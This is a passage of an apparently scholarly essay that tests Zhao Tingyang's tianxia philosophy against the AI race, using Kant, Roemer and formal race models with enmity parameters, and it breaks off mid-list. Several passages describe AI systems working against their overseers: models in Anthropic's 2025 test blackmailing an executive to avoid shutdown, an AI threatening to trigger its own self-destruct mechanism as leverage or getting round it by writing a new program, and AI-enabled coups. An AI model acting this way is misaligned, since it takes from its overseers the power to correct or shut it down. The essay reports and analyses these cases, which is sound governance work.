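The imitation test resembles Immanuel Kant's rule that one should act only on a principle that one could will to become a universal law. Kant's best-known example is a man who borrows money with a false promise to repay it. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises and the man could not get his loan, so Zhao would call the strategy self-defeating.

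For Kant, however, a false promise is wrong even if nobody will ever copy it. Zhao predicts that others will copy it, which gives even people who do not care about morality a self-interested reason to avoid it. But his argument fails when that prediction is false.

When Hans Feger, who chaired the Berlin debate, compared tianxia with Kant's universalism, Zhao called the categorical imperative a work of great wisdom that leaves out what lies beyond the individual subject. He proposed adding two more kinds of imperative. One would cover what people must accept to deal with each other at all, such as not using a private language in conversation. The other would govern relations and take the form "p if and only if q". Zhao and colleagues report that he also suggested his new golden rule might be an imperative. These proposals don't address how to deal with a rival who ignores all three kinds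 of imperative.

The economist John Roemer has turned Kant's idea into a precise alternative to Nash equilibrium. A player looking for a Nash equilibrium asks whether to change their own choice while everyone else's stays the same. In Roemer's *Kantian equilibrium*, players ask which choice they would like everyone to make. In the race game, everyone gets 3 if all show restraint and 1 if all race, so they choose restraint. When people choose different amounts, such as how many fish to catch, each asks whether they would want everyone to increase or reduce their catch by the same proportion. In models of a shared fishery, this can prevent the overfishing that results when each person considers only their own catch.

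Roemer treats this equilibrium as the result of a different way of reasoning, which people adopt when they see themselves as facing a common problem and trust others to reason in the same way. He does not claim that selfish players will reach it by copying the most successful strategy. His account therefore relies less on imitation than Zhao's test does, but it does not help a Kantian whose rival is looking for a Nash equilibrium. The Kantian gets 0 because she restrains while the rival races.

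Both approaches work best when the players are in similar positions. Suppose the leading state proposes that whoever has the best AI should set the rules. It can sincerely want everyone to adopt this principle. The other states can copy the principle, but that will not give them the best AI.

### How long copying takes

Zhao's argument assumes that a victim can copy the aggressor or retaliate before the aggressor has gained enough to make the aggression worthwhile. In the German foreword he says that revenge comes "langfristig", in the long run. But an aggressor may not care about the long run, or may use the time to make revenge impossible.

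To see how much the timing matters, suppose two developers play the race game once a month for three years. If both hold back throughout, each gets 108 points. If A instead races from the start and B holds back until it has worked out how to copy A, A gets 4 points a month during its lead and 1 a month once both are racing.

| How long B takes to catch up | A's total over three years |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 45 |
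| 7 months | 57 |
| 14 months | 78 |
| 24 months | 108 |
| Never | 144 |

Racing beats restraint only if the lead lasts more than two thirds of the period A cares about. If A looks three years ahead, the lead must last more than two years. But a company that will run out of money in nine months, or a government facing an election then, may not look that far ahead. Over nine months, racing with a seven-month lead earns A 30 points, while restraint earns 27.

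### A world in which everyone is weak

Stefan Gosepath's objection about a ruler who can dominate the others for a long time is especially serious here, because it concerns the last row of the table. The imitation test gives such a ruler no reason to stop. His subjects may understand how he came to power and would gladly copy him, but they can't.

Zhao completely agreed on this point. He mentioned Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which raises the possibility that the universe is full of civilizations with no morality. He said that morality is a human miracle that exists only in a society where everyone is weak, and he thought Nietzsche was right that only the weak need it. He added that human beings are lucky that all of them are weak, because this allowed them to develop civilization and use reason against tyranny.

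This is a large concession, because Zhao had promised a case against domination that did not rest on ethics, and his case assumes that nobody is strong enough to dominate the rest. Hobbes made the same assumption explicitly when he wrote that even the weakest man can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. The assumption has been safe for individuals, since even the most powerful dictator has to sleep and needs soldiers to guard him and officials to carry out his orders.

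AI might change this even within a country. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI systems could do the work of the soldiers and officials whose refusal to cooperate has often stopped people from seizing power. A ruler with enough obedient AI systems would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

States are less equal than individuals in their ability to hurt each other. One person with a knife can kill another, but Luxembourg cannot do comparable harm to the United States. Between states, the protection that Zhao relies on comes mostly from alliances, from trade that neither side wants to lose, and in a few cases from nuclear weapons. The question for AI is whether the leading state could overcome these protections before its rivals caught up.

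### Could a lead in AI become permanent?

So far, followers have caught up quickly. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best models whose weights anyone can download were about three months behind the best models of any kind. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In the table above, A gets less from even a 14-month lead than it would have got from restraint.

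These estimates are good evidence that copying works, but they probably slightly understate how long it takes. They cover released models, and a developer may have a better one that it uses only internally. They also measure how far behind followers are when they are racing too, and a developer that had spent the time on safety work would be further behind. Matching a leader's test scores also does not give a follower enough chips to run as many copies of its model as the leader can.

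The leader might also expect this race to end differently from earlier ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Suppose there is a chance w that A's lead becomes permanent, and that otherwise B catches up after seven months. If permanent dominance is worth 4 a month, A should race only if w is above about 59 per cent. If dominance is worth 40 a month, because the winner can take whatever it likes, 4 per cent is enough. People who disagree about the chance of a decisive advantage may therefore give the leader the same advice if they think the prize is big enough.

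The main argument that a small lead could become permanent is that AI can speed up AI research. If a leader's systems make its research ten times as fast, a seven-month lead equals 70 months of research at the old speed. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a race in which this happens within a few years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar argument in January 2025 when he defended restrictions on selling chips to China. He was unsure how long an American lead would last, but thought "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

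Others expect the advantage to be smaller. Faster thinking does not help much if researchers must wait for chips, factories or the results of experiments. The follower's research may also speed up only a few months later, and the follower can learn from the leader's publications and products or steal its secrets. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", argued in 2025 that its effects depend on how fast businesses and governments adopt it, and that adoption usually takes decades. If they are right, a country could have the best models for a year without gaining much power over anyone.

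History offers some support to both sides. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted 49 months, much longer than the gaps Epoch AI found. The monopoly did not lead to American rule over the world. But the United States had few bombs in those years and had just finished a long war, and it could not use its bombs to design better bombs.

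A rival can also respond without catching up. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, also from 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state which saw a rival nearing dominance would sabotage that rival's AI projects, first by hacking and if necessary by attacking its data centres. They believe fear of sabotage could deter states from seeking dominance, much as fear of retaliation deters nuclear attack. Zhao's argument would then hold, because the follower would retaliate before the lead became permanent. But the follower would have to notice in time, and rapid software progress inside an existing data centre is much harder to see than a new missile site.

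Nuclear weapons may give more reliable protection. To dominate Russia or China, a leader in AI would have to be confident of destroying or stopping nearly all their warheads. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI was unlikely to make this possible soon. Finding every submarine and mobile launcher at once is extremely difficult, and the defender can use AI to hide them better. Companies don't have this protection, however, and one that falls behind can go bankrupt.

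The same is true of most countries. If the United States and China stay within a few months of each other and keep their nuclear weapons, each has reason to fear the other's retaliation. Neither has much reason to fear Kenya or Peru, which cannot build a competing model or punish those who do. The imitation test might give the two leaders a reason not to harm each other, but still let them impose the harm from their AI on everybody else.

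## What Zhao himself proposes for advanced AI

Zhao has been writing about AI since at least 2018, mostly about a danger that would threaten every country, including the United States and China. He fears that people will build a machine far more capable than they are, with a will of its own. He proposes technical precautions, a ban, and a world authority strong enough to enforce the ban. His two principles of cooperation play a much smaller part in these proposals than one might expect.

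### From self-driving cars to superintelligence

Jeffrey Ding, who translated Chinese writing on AI every week, introduced English readers to Zhao's long essay on AI in 2018. He devoted *ChinAI Newsletter #14* to it and headed the issue "The Bostrom of China?", after Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had made the risk of uncontrollable AI widely known. The comparison sets Zhao apart from the many Chinese philosophers who, according to an essay in the magazine Noema, do not believe that machine intelligence will exceed human intelligence. According to the same essay, there has been less panic about existential risk in the East than in the West.

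Zhao separates near-term worries from the long-term danger of superintelligence. Ding lists four near-term ones: a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, people becoming estranged from one another, and AI weapons. Zhao is fairly relaxed about unemployment, because earlier technologies created new jobs to replace the old ones. He worries more that people will lose the experience of work, and lose interest in each other once machines provide every service. This would also weaken his own case for relational rationality, which assumes that people exist only with others. Someone whose machines met all his needs would have less reason to care whether his neighbours were hostile.

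Zhao also expects people to fight over what AI and gene editing can offer. A privileged class could keep longer lives and enhanced intelligence for itself, and stop everyone else from catching up. The excluded majority might then prefer mutual destruction to permanent inferiority. Zhao thinks such a war could destroy humanity before any machine could.

### The self-conscious machine

In *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, Zhao (2019) argues that the long-term danger of AI lies in its self-consciousness "rather than its capacity". He believes people can control any machine that lacks self-awareness, so he considers a program that beats everyone at Go, or even a robot that can do any job, harmless. The danger begins when an AI can reflect on its own system and remake it with new rules. An AI that invented a general language of its own, as capable as human language, could do whatever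 it liked.

Zhao developed the argument in a short book published in Chinese in 2022. *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Xuejian Zhou's review of that book, explains that the "myth" is the arrival of a self-conscious superintelligence and the "elegy" is what its arrival would mean for human beings. With its own language, such an AI could reinterpret and redefine every program it ran on, including any that people had written to restrain it.

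Zhao doubts that today's machines could reach this point by improving step by step. He argues that no algorithm can change its own preset rules, just as a mathematical system does not refer to itself until somebody like Kurt Gödel makes it do so. This argument is weak. Gödel built his self-referring sentence out of ordinary arithmetic, which was already in the system. In 1938 Stephen Kleene proved a theorem which implies that a computer program can obtain its own complete text and work on it. Ordinary programs can therefore examine and rewrite themselves, and the mathematics does not require them to be conscious.

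Zhao thinks that teaching AI human values, which many people hope will make it safe, would make it more dangerous, because people have always found reasons for enmity in their desires and values. He asks whose values the AI would learn, and expects it to look down on people who held different ones. He also predicts that a self-conscious AI would delete any ethical code that served only human interests, as we would delete a virus. If a superintelligence appears, he hopes it will have no desires or emotions, like a mind that has attained Buddhahood. But it is hard to see why a mind without desires would delete anything, so his prediction is about a very different machine from the one he hopes for.

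### Does the danger begin with self-consciousness?

Even simple programs make Zhao's premise hard to maintain. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. It spread much faster than he had intended and slowed thousands of machines almost to a standstill. Experts were able to stop it within days because it was crude. A more capable program could hide better without being any more conscious.

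AI agents are a harder case for him. In 2025 Anthropic tested language models from several developers in a fictional company, and some of them threatened to reveal an executive's affair to stop him from shutting them down. Zhao could say that these models were not self-conscious, but then he would have to accept that machines can work against the people in charge of them without being self-conscious. If he said instead that they were self-conscious in the sense that matters, the danger he wanted to prevent would already exist.

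Zhao has no agreed way of deciding between these answers. Qin Zizhong, who takes up Zhao's question in a Chinese article on the limits of AI minds, objects that Zhao only defines human self-consciousness and does not show how an AI would acquire it or how anyone could test for it. Zhao's nearest thing to a test is Alan Turing's, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. Zhao treats command of language as equivalent to the capacity for self-awareness, and wrote that no machine had yet passed. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked people to chat for five minutes with a person and a machine and then say which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a particular character, 73 per cent of the time. Zhao might fairly reply that five minutes is too short to prove much, but he would then need a different test.

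Anthropic's experiment also shows that reflection does not guarantee good conduct. Some of the models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then went ahead with it. This result does not depend on whether the models were conscious.

Neither Morris's program nor these models threatened the human species, and Zhao may still be right that the worst outcomes require a machine with a will of its own. But a law that applied only to self-conscious AI would not have covered Morris's program, and nobody could say whether it covered the models. A regulator would do better to ask what a system can do and what it does without permission.

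### Energy, a detonator and a ban

Zhao's first condition for living safely with a superintelligence is an almost unlimited supply of energy, from very efficient solar power or nuclear fusion, so that people and machines do not compete for the means of survival. This would remove one motive for conflict without anyone having to reason differently. But whether the supply is almost unlimited depends on how fast demand grows. If a superintelligence used 1 per cent of the supply and doubled its use every year, it would need the entire supply in less than seven years. Zhao also expects a self-conscious AI to want freedom from human rules, and abundant energy would not settle a conflict over that freedom.

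Zhao also proposes that the AI contain a self-destruct mechanism. If the AI tried to change or delete its own program or the mechanism, it would irreversibly destroy itself. Zhao calls this the "Gödelian Program Detonator" and admits that it is a philosophical fancy and that building it depends on science. He hopes that the AI could never disarm it because, as he reads Gödel, every system has problems it cannot resolve. Gödel actually proved that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. This doesn't rule out a clever program getting round a particular safeguard. For example, the AI could leave its own program alone and write a new one, without a detonator, to run on another computer.

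Zhao sees other weaknesses. The AI might find an unforeseen way to crack the mechanism. It might also go mad and try to destroy itself after people had come to depend on it completely, and its death could then send civilization back to pre-modern times. A sane AI could exploit the same dependence. Trying to delete the detonator would set it off, so the AI could threaten to do that unless people gave it what it wanted.

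The detonator also fits badly with Zhao's general view of conflict. He told the Berlin philosophers that deterrence has never resolved a deep conflict, yet he proposes to control a new kind of mind by threatening to destroy it.

Zhao concludes that the only completely safe option is to ban the development of all-powerful AI that can reflect on itself. He argues that people can control an AI only if it has "flawed intelligence". He supports the ban with *shengsheng*, an idea from the ancient *Book of Changes* that roughly means the continued flourishing of life. On this view, people may make things only to secure the future, so they should not develop any technology capable of destroying the human species. Taken literally, this rule is as strict as maximin, since it rules out even the smallest chance of disaster. It also gives little guidance to a developer whose rival will build the technology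 anyway.

### An authority above the states

Zhao does not expect ethics to hold back a technology once money and political power are behind it. He therefore wants a world constitution and a system to enforce it, which is tianxia. Zhou says an important use of this system is to limit high-risk behaviour through global authority, and hopes this will work in practice as well as in theory. The United Nations could not do this as it stands because, as Zhao and colleagues record him saying, its power is not higher than that of nation-states.

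We can use the race game to see what such an authority would need, although Zhao does not do this himself. Racing always earns a developer 1 more than restraint. If the authority catches a fraction s of those who race and fines them F, restraint is the better choice when s × F exceeds 1. The fine must be above 2 if the authority catches half of them, and above 10 if it catches a tenth. But a fine is useless if the forbidden system escapes control first, or makes its owner too powerful to punish, so inspectors would have to find the project before it succeeded.

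This requires a strong centre, whereas the ancient Zhou deliberately kept their centre weak enough for its members to resist. A state with a long lead in AI might have little to fear from such a centre. If the centre itself controlled the best AI, its members would have little chance of rising against it. Zhao is aware of this second danger. He said in Berlin that he could already hear the footsteps of a new despotism that would rule through technology.

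Someone must also decide which projects are too risky. Zhao's general answer is "smart democracy", in which people vote for what they want and experts then decide what is feasible. In the Berlin version, a committee of scientists and a committee of humanities scholars cast the deciding votes. Applying this to AI goes beyond what Zhao says, but it would let experts block a popular but dangerous project. Hanafi objected that experts are often divided along political lines. Zhao answered that one could choose them by reputation, for instance leading scientists who have won major prizes, and cut any secret financial links. This would not be enough for AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for the same line of research. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could lead to human extinction, but LeCun thinks such fears are badly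 mistaken.

Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, but they hardly appear in Zhao's theory. Christian Neuhäuser, a philosopher at Dortmund, pointed out in Berlin that Zhao's book criticizes the rise of technological power without mentioning companies. He asked how tianxia would arrange and control them. Zhao said the question was especially important and that he was ashamed to have done so little research on it.

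Timing is also a problem. Zhao told Neuhäuser that tianxia would need new technologies, including AI, quantum technology, controlled fusion and a global currency. If the authority can exist only after AI is well advanced, it may come too late to stop the project it was meant to forbid.

### Where the two principles come in

Relational rationality and Confucian improvement appear in Zhao's discussion of AI only as part of his general description of tianxia. He says that individual rationality leads to prisoner's dilemmas and free riding, and that giving priority to relational rationality avoids them. He does not work out what a developer should do if a rival chooses to race, and he does not answer Luise Müller's question about central power. Control would rest with the authority, and the two principles could at most help to explain why states should set it up and what it should aim for.

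They do even less for relations between people and a superintelligence. Zhao expects a self-conscious AI to put its own interests first, which is individual rationality, so he does not expect the strongest party in his story to be relationally rational. This fits his remark that morality exists only where everyone is weak, since a superintelligence would not be weak.

Confucian improvement could even hinder the ban. Suppose one developer is far ahead and racing alone. If all goes well, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. With probability d, its system escapes control and both get −10. If both obeyed a ban, each would get 3. The rival gains from the ban whatever d is. The leader can expect 4 − 14d if it keeps racing, so it gains from the ban only if d is more than 1/14, or about 7 per cent. A leader that puts the risk at 2 per cent would expect to lose from the ban, and could object that it is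 not a Confucian improvement.

Zhao's pessimism about the benefits of AI creates a further difficulty. He says that some things are desirable only when they belong to a few, and that the best things in life are always scarce. If enhanced intelligence is valuable mainly because other people lack it, each person who gains it does so at others' expense, and no way of distributing it is a Confucian improvement. An authority could forbid or ration it, but could not use it to make everybody better off.

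Zhao comes close to discussing an AI race when he writes about AI weapons and wars over enhancement, but he does not analyse a contest between developers who cut safety to be first. His main explanation for why people build dangerous AI is cultural. He argues that modern people came to think they could define themselves without regard to nature, history or one another, and that creating a superior being is the logical conclusion. This might explain why someone wants to build a superintelligence, but it does not explain why a developer who fears the result would hurry, which is the problem in the race game. Using his principles to advise rivals in such a race therefore goes beyond his own work on AI, though it is a natural extension.

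His more recent remarks do not settle the matter. In 2023 he told Hanafi that super AI might one day work together with human minds and make democracy smarter and "less ideological". This is hard to reconcile with a ban, unless he meant an AI without self-consciousness. By June 2026 he sounded less hopeful. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) includes his recommendation of a book by Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University. In it he wrote that all response strategies have shortcomings and "may prove ineffective", and hoped that time would wait for humanity.

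Yang disagrees with Zhao about the source of the danger. He thinks the greatest threat from a superintelligence is its autonomous logic rather than malevolence, because even an AI that shared our values could do enormous damage by pursuing a human goal without limit. He proposes a mutually beneficial compact between people and superintelligence. This is closer in spirit to Confucian improvement than any of Zhao's own safety conditions are, but people would still need some way to make a much stronger partner keep the agreement.

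## Hostility in formal models of the AI race

Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built the mathematical models of an AI race that Zhao's work lacks. Several of these models include a parameter for hostility between the rivals, so we can use them to examine what would happen if relational rationality made the rivals less hostile.

### Enmity as a number

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

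A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity*. A team with e = 0 does not mind who succeeds, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave aside enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe success.

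Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − d. It would then win, and could expect about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. So it has no reason to overtake as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − d,

which is the same as s ≤ d/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so its safety level is the smaller of 1 and d/e. Here are the results for a lead of 0.2:

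| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0 |

At an enmity of 0.2, the laggard would still rather win, but it would have to cut its safety to 0.8, and the 20 per cent chance of disaster cancels out everything it would gain. Without any enforcement, less hostility has ended a race that would have led to disaster four times out of five.

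This works less well in a close race. If the lead is only 0.02, an enmity of 0.2 leaves the leader's safety at 0.1. If the teams are exactly level, any enmity reduces safety to zero.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. Each team then chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the teams' enmity, n is the number of teams and μ is the highest capability a team can have. A larger μ means that skill matters more relative to skipping precautions. Doubling the number of teams lowers safety as much as doubling their enmity. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2.

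For two teams with μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0 |
| Its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest, because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind does not know whether cutting corners will help. Either of the other two cases can be safer, depending on the parameter values. If μ is 2 and e is 1, the risk is 33 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when it knows both.

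Extra teams usually add to the danger. When all capabilities are known, μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42 to 67 per cent. The exception is when capabilities are private and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

### What lower enmity would and would not achieve

If relational rationality lowers the enmity e, it changes what the teams want, and each team still pursues what it wants by individual rationality. An enmity equal to the leader's advantage is low enough for full safety, so the teams do not have to reach e = 0, where every outcome is worth the same to both and they meet Zhao's condition of gaining and losing together. A contract that linked their payoffs could have the same effect without changing how they felt about each other.

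The model does not include a way to lower enmity (e). Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technologies, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. How well these measures can work depends on where the enmity comes from. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) observe that enmity can be high because two states are old rivals, or because losing the race would seriously damage the loser's security. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if it had been competing with Britain instead of Germany. Zhao's principle is better suited to old rivalries than to the security problem, because a government that has stopped hating its rival may still worry about what the rival's next government will do with a far stronger AI.

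Whose enmity falls also matters. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, e, but their calculation for two teams uses only the laggard's. The leader wants to win whatever its own enmity is, so how safe it can be without losing the lead depends on its advantage and the laggard's enmity. If the laggard's enmity is 1, even a friendly leader with an advantage of 0.2 must cut its safety to 0.2, but a hostile leader can be completely safe if the laggard is friendly.

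The laggard therefore has a reason to pretend to be less hostile than it is. Suppose its enmity is 1 but it convinces the leader that the figure is 0.2. The leader chooses full safety, and the laggard wins by choosing a safety level just under 0.8. Its expected payoff is now about 0.8. In an open race it would have got nothing, because it considers the leader's success as bad as a disaster. A leader that was just as hostile would get nothing, instead of the 0.2 it could expect in an open race. Such a leader will want evidence that the laggard is friendly, but evidence plays no part in the model because the teams know each other's enmity from the start.

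The deception makes a disaster less likely, reducing the chance from 80 per cent in the open race to 20 per cent. Even the leader is better off being deceived if its own enmity is below 0.75, because it then prefers a fairly careful rival's victory to a reckless victory of its own. A friendly leader would therefore have reason to commit itself to full safety before the laggard chose, if it could, even if it knew the laggard was hostile. Relational rationality on one side would then remove three quarters of the risk, but the more hostile side would get the AI. Whether everyone else would be better off depends on what the winner does next.

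### Luck and secrecy

In *Racing to the Precipice* the higher score always wins, which is why hostility is so dangerous when the teams are level. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so a higher score only makes victory more likely. How much more likely depends on a number m, the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 2 and a 73 per cent chance when m is 10.

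For two equally capable states that know they are equal, these assumptions imply a safety level of 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity. If m is 10, safety is 0.2 at an enmity of 1, 0.4 at 0.5 and complete at 0.2. If m is 2, safety is complete even at an enmity of 1, because cutting corners improves a state's chances too little to justify the danger. Equally capable rivals can therefore be safe despite some enmity, provided that luck plays a large enough part. As luck disappears, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

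In this model, higher enmity never makes states choose more safety, whatever they know about each other. Enmity does the most harm when the race is decisive and when the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. A state's own precautions then protect it less, so it takes fewer, and the danger can reach its maximum while enmity is still low.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also correct an implausible result in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. When each team knows only its own capability, the earlier model gives a one in three chance of disaster at zero enmity (e = 0, for two teams with μ = 1), even though teams that do not care who wins have no reason to take risks. In the later model, safety becomes complete as enmity approaches zero.

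They also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about openness. In one example, with an enmity of 0.9, the race is safer when states know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own, unless m is above about 6. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up. The Americans could not check the claim, believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

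### Waiting until the technology is safe

States can also wait, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) includes this option in a model that runs over many periods. Two states gradually learn about a technology, which they can use without risk once they reach the highest of three levels of knowledge. Before then, each can deploy a version early or wait. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and each state loses 1 in a disaster, where e is between 0 and 1.

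Suppose both states are at the middle level, and each could deploy a modest version that has a 12 per cent chance of ending the race, including a 1 per cent chance of disaster. If both wait, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected payoff is −e/2. Deploying early gives a state a 12 per cent chance of avoiding that expected loss, which is worth 0.06e, but the extra risk of disaster lowers its expected payoff by 0.01. It should therefore wait if e is below one sixth. As in the earlier models, hostility only has to fall below a threshold, not to zero.

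In the safest equilibrium, more enmity either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged. But the effect of other policies can depend on how hostile the states are. When enmity is high and the laggard has a fair chance of winning by gambling, the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because it can then compete without being reckless. When enmity is lower, the laggard prefers to wait while it is behind, and catching up makes it more dangerous.

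Safety research can also increase the risk of disaster. In an example with an enmity of 0.3 and one state a step behind, neither state deploys its most powerful version early if doing so has more than about a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If the chance is below about 17 per cent, both do. Reducing it from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start deploying early. Stafford and colleagues find that low enmity makes this problem worse in one respect, since safety has to improve by more before the total risk falls. Friendly rivals are already careful, so a small safety improvement prevents fewer disasters and can make them give up more of their caution.

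### Races in which the careless hurt themselves

Some models contain no hostility. In *To regulate or not* (2019), The Anh Han and colleagues study a population of developers who must complete a certain number of steps to win. Careful developers take safety precautions, which reduces their payoff, while careless ones move faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their own gains. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same game, in which developers share the market in proportion to their speed and careless ones earn nothing if they are caught.

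*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) puts people and language models into a race of this type and finds that the people behave in more varied ways. If the market is worth 4 a round, safety costs 1 and a careless company is one and a half times as fast as a careful one, two careful companies earn 1 each per round and two careless ones earn 2 each. If only one is careless, it earns 2.4 and the careful one earns 0.6. The company that gets furthest also wins a prize of 100, which the two share if they tie. Carelessness raises a company's income in every round, so the only reason to avoid it is the risk that builds up for the company itself.

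If a careless company risked exposure in each round, as in the 2020 model, the chance of exposure would have to be above 58 per cent for the company's income against a careful rival to fall below 1. Regulators could achieve the same effect with fines or inspections. None of these measures depends on how the companies feel about each other.

Relational rationality would have a smaller role here than in the earlier models. A careless company takes 0.4 from its rival each round, and perhaps the rival's half of the prize, but it cannot bring disaster on the rival. This assumption suits a company that loses its customers after releasing a faulty product, but not an AI that nobody can control, because the damage would not be limited to its maker.

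### Enough danger to stop an enemy

Danger can also hold back rivals that remain completely hostile. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence, namely that whoever gets it first gains a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. They argue that if this is true, a race risks three disasters: a war started by a rival that fears defeat, loss of control over the AI, and the end of democracy at home once a few people control such a weapon.

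They conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, both states get 10 if neither builds superintelligence and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back if p is more than one in nine, or about 11 per cent. Inspections would not have to be perfect to provide that much confidence.

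Katzke and Futerman chose these payoffs to illustrate their argument, and much depends on the 2. A government that trusts its engineers and does not fear for its own democracy might value winning alone at 11, and would then race no matter how much it trusted its rival.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which the decision to build superintelligence depends on hostility. The United States thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling its superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if it does not. Katzke and Futerman count Chinese dominance as just as bad as loss of control, which amounts to an enmity of 1, so the United States builds and accepts a 10 per cent risk to avoid a 20 per cent one. If its enmity were instead e, and China were as likely as the United States to keep control of its system, holding back would carry an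 expected loss of 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9e). This is less than the expected loss of 0.1 from building if e is below about 0.44. If these were the only dangers, a United States with enmity below that level would hold back even without an agreement.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let both hostility and danger vary. Two states choose between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which has an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is a loss of C, which can be greater than 1. The *winner's advantage* W runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much worse it is to lose than to win. It includes hostility, but also how far the benefits spread to the loser and how quickly the winner can turn them into military power.

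Suppose, to simplify, that the two states are equally capable and that a state that races always beats one that pauses. If both pause, each has an expected payoff of 1 − W/2. If one breaks the pause, its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15C. When W is 1, the pause holds only if C is above about 2.3, so a catastrophe must be more than twice as bad as a safe win is good. When W is 0.7, the pause holds if C is above about 1.3. The full model is more complicated, but Roussel and colleagues also find that a smaller winner's advantage lets states pause at a lower C.

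A state can therefore come to favour a pause because it fears its rival less or because it fears the technology more. Roussel and colleagues hope that fear of the technology, which they think is growing, will lead states to pause. Neither state would then have to judge whether the other's friendliness is genuine, though each would still have to know that the other is afraid. They also find cases in which only the leader is afraid enough to pause, and the laggard uses the opportunity to race.

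### When a harmful rival makes restraint easier

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses ψ to measure rivalry between two powers. Each values its own capability minus ψ times the other's, much as Grieco's states mind a gap in gains. The paper argues that because ψ is greater than zero, a power that pauses while its rival races becomes less secure, so both reduce safety to the minimum. But neither power controls the other's capability, so racing raises a power's own score by the same amount whatever ψ is, even zero. If both race and each gains 1 in capability, each power's score changes by 1 − ψ, so the race benefits both when ψ is below 1 and harms both when it is above 1. Lowering rivalry would improve the outcome of such a race for both powers, but it would not stop them from racing.

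In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. The heads of several rival companies soon supported the idea. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model rivals that can watch and respond to each other, and ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

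In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop, from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own technology advances and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does, with α greater than β. If the risk of disaster per unit of time stays constant above the safety threshold, the outcome depends on how it compares with two values:

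- Below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting restraint is impossible.
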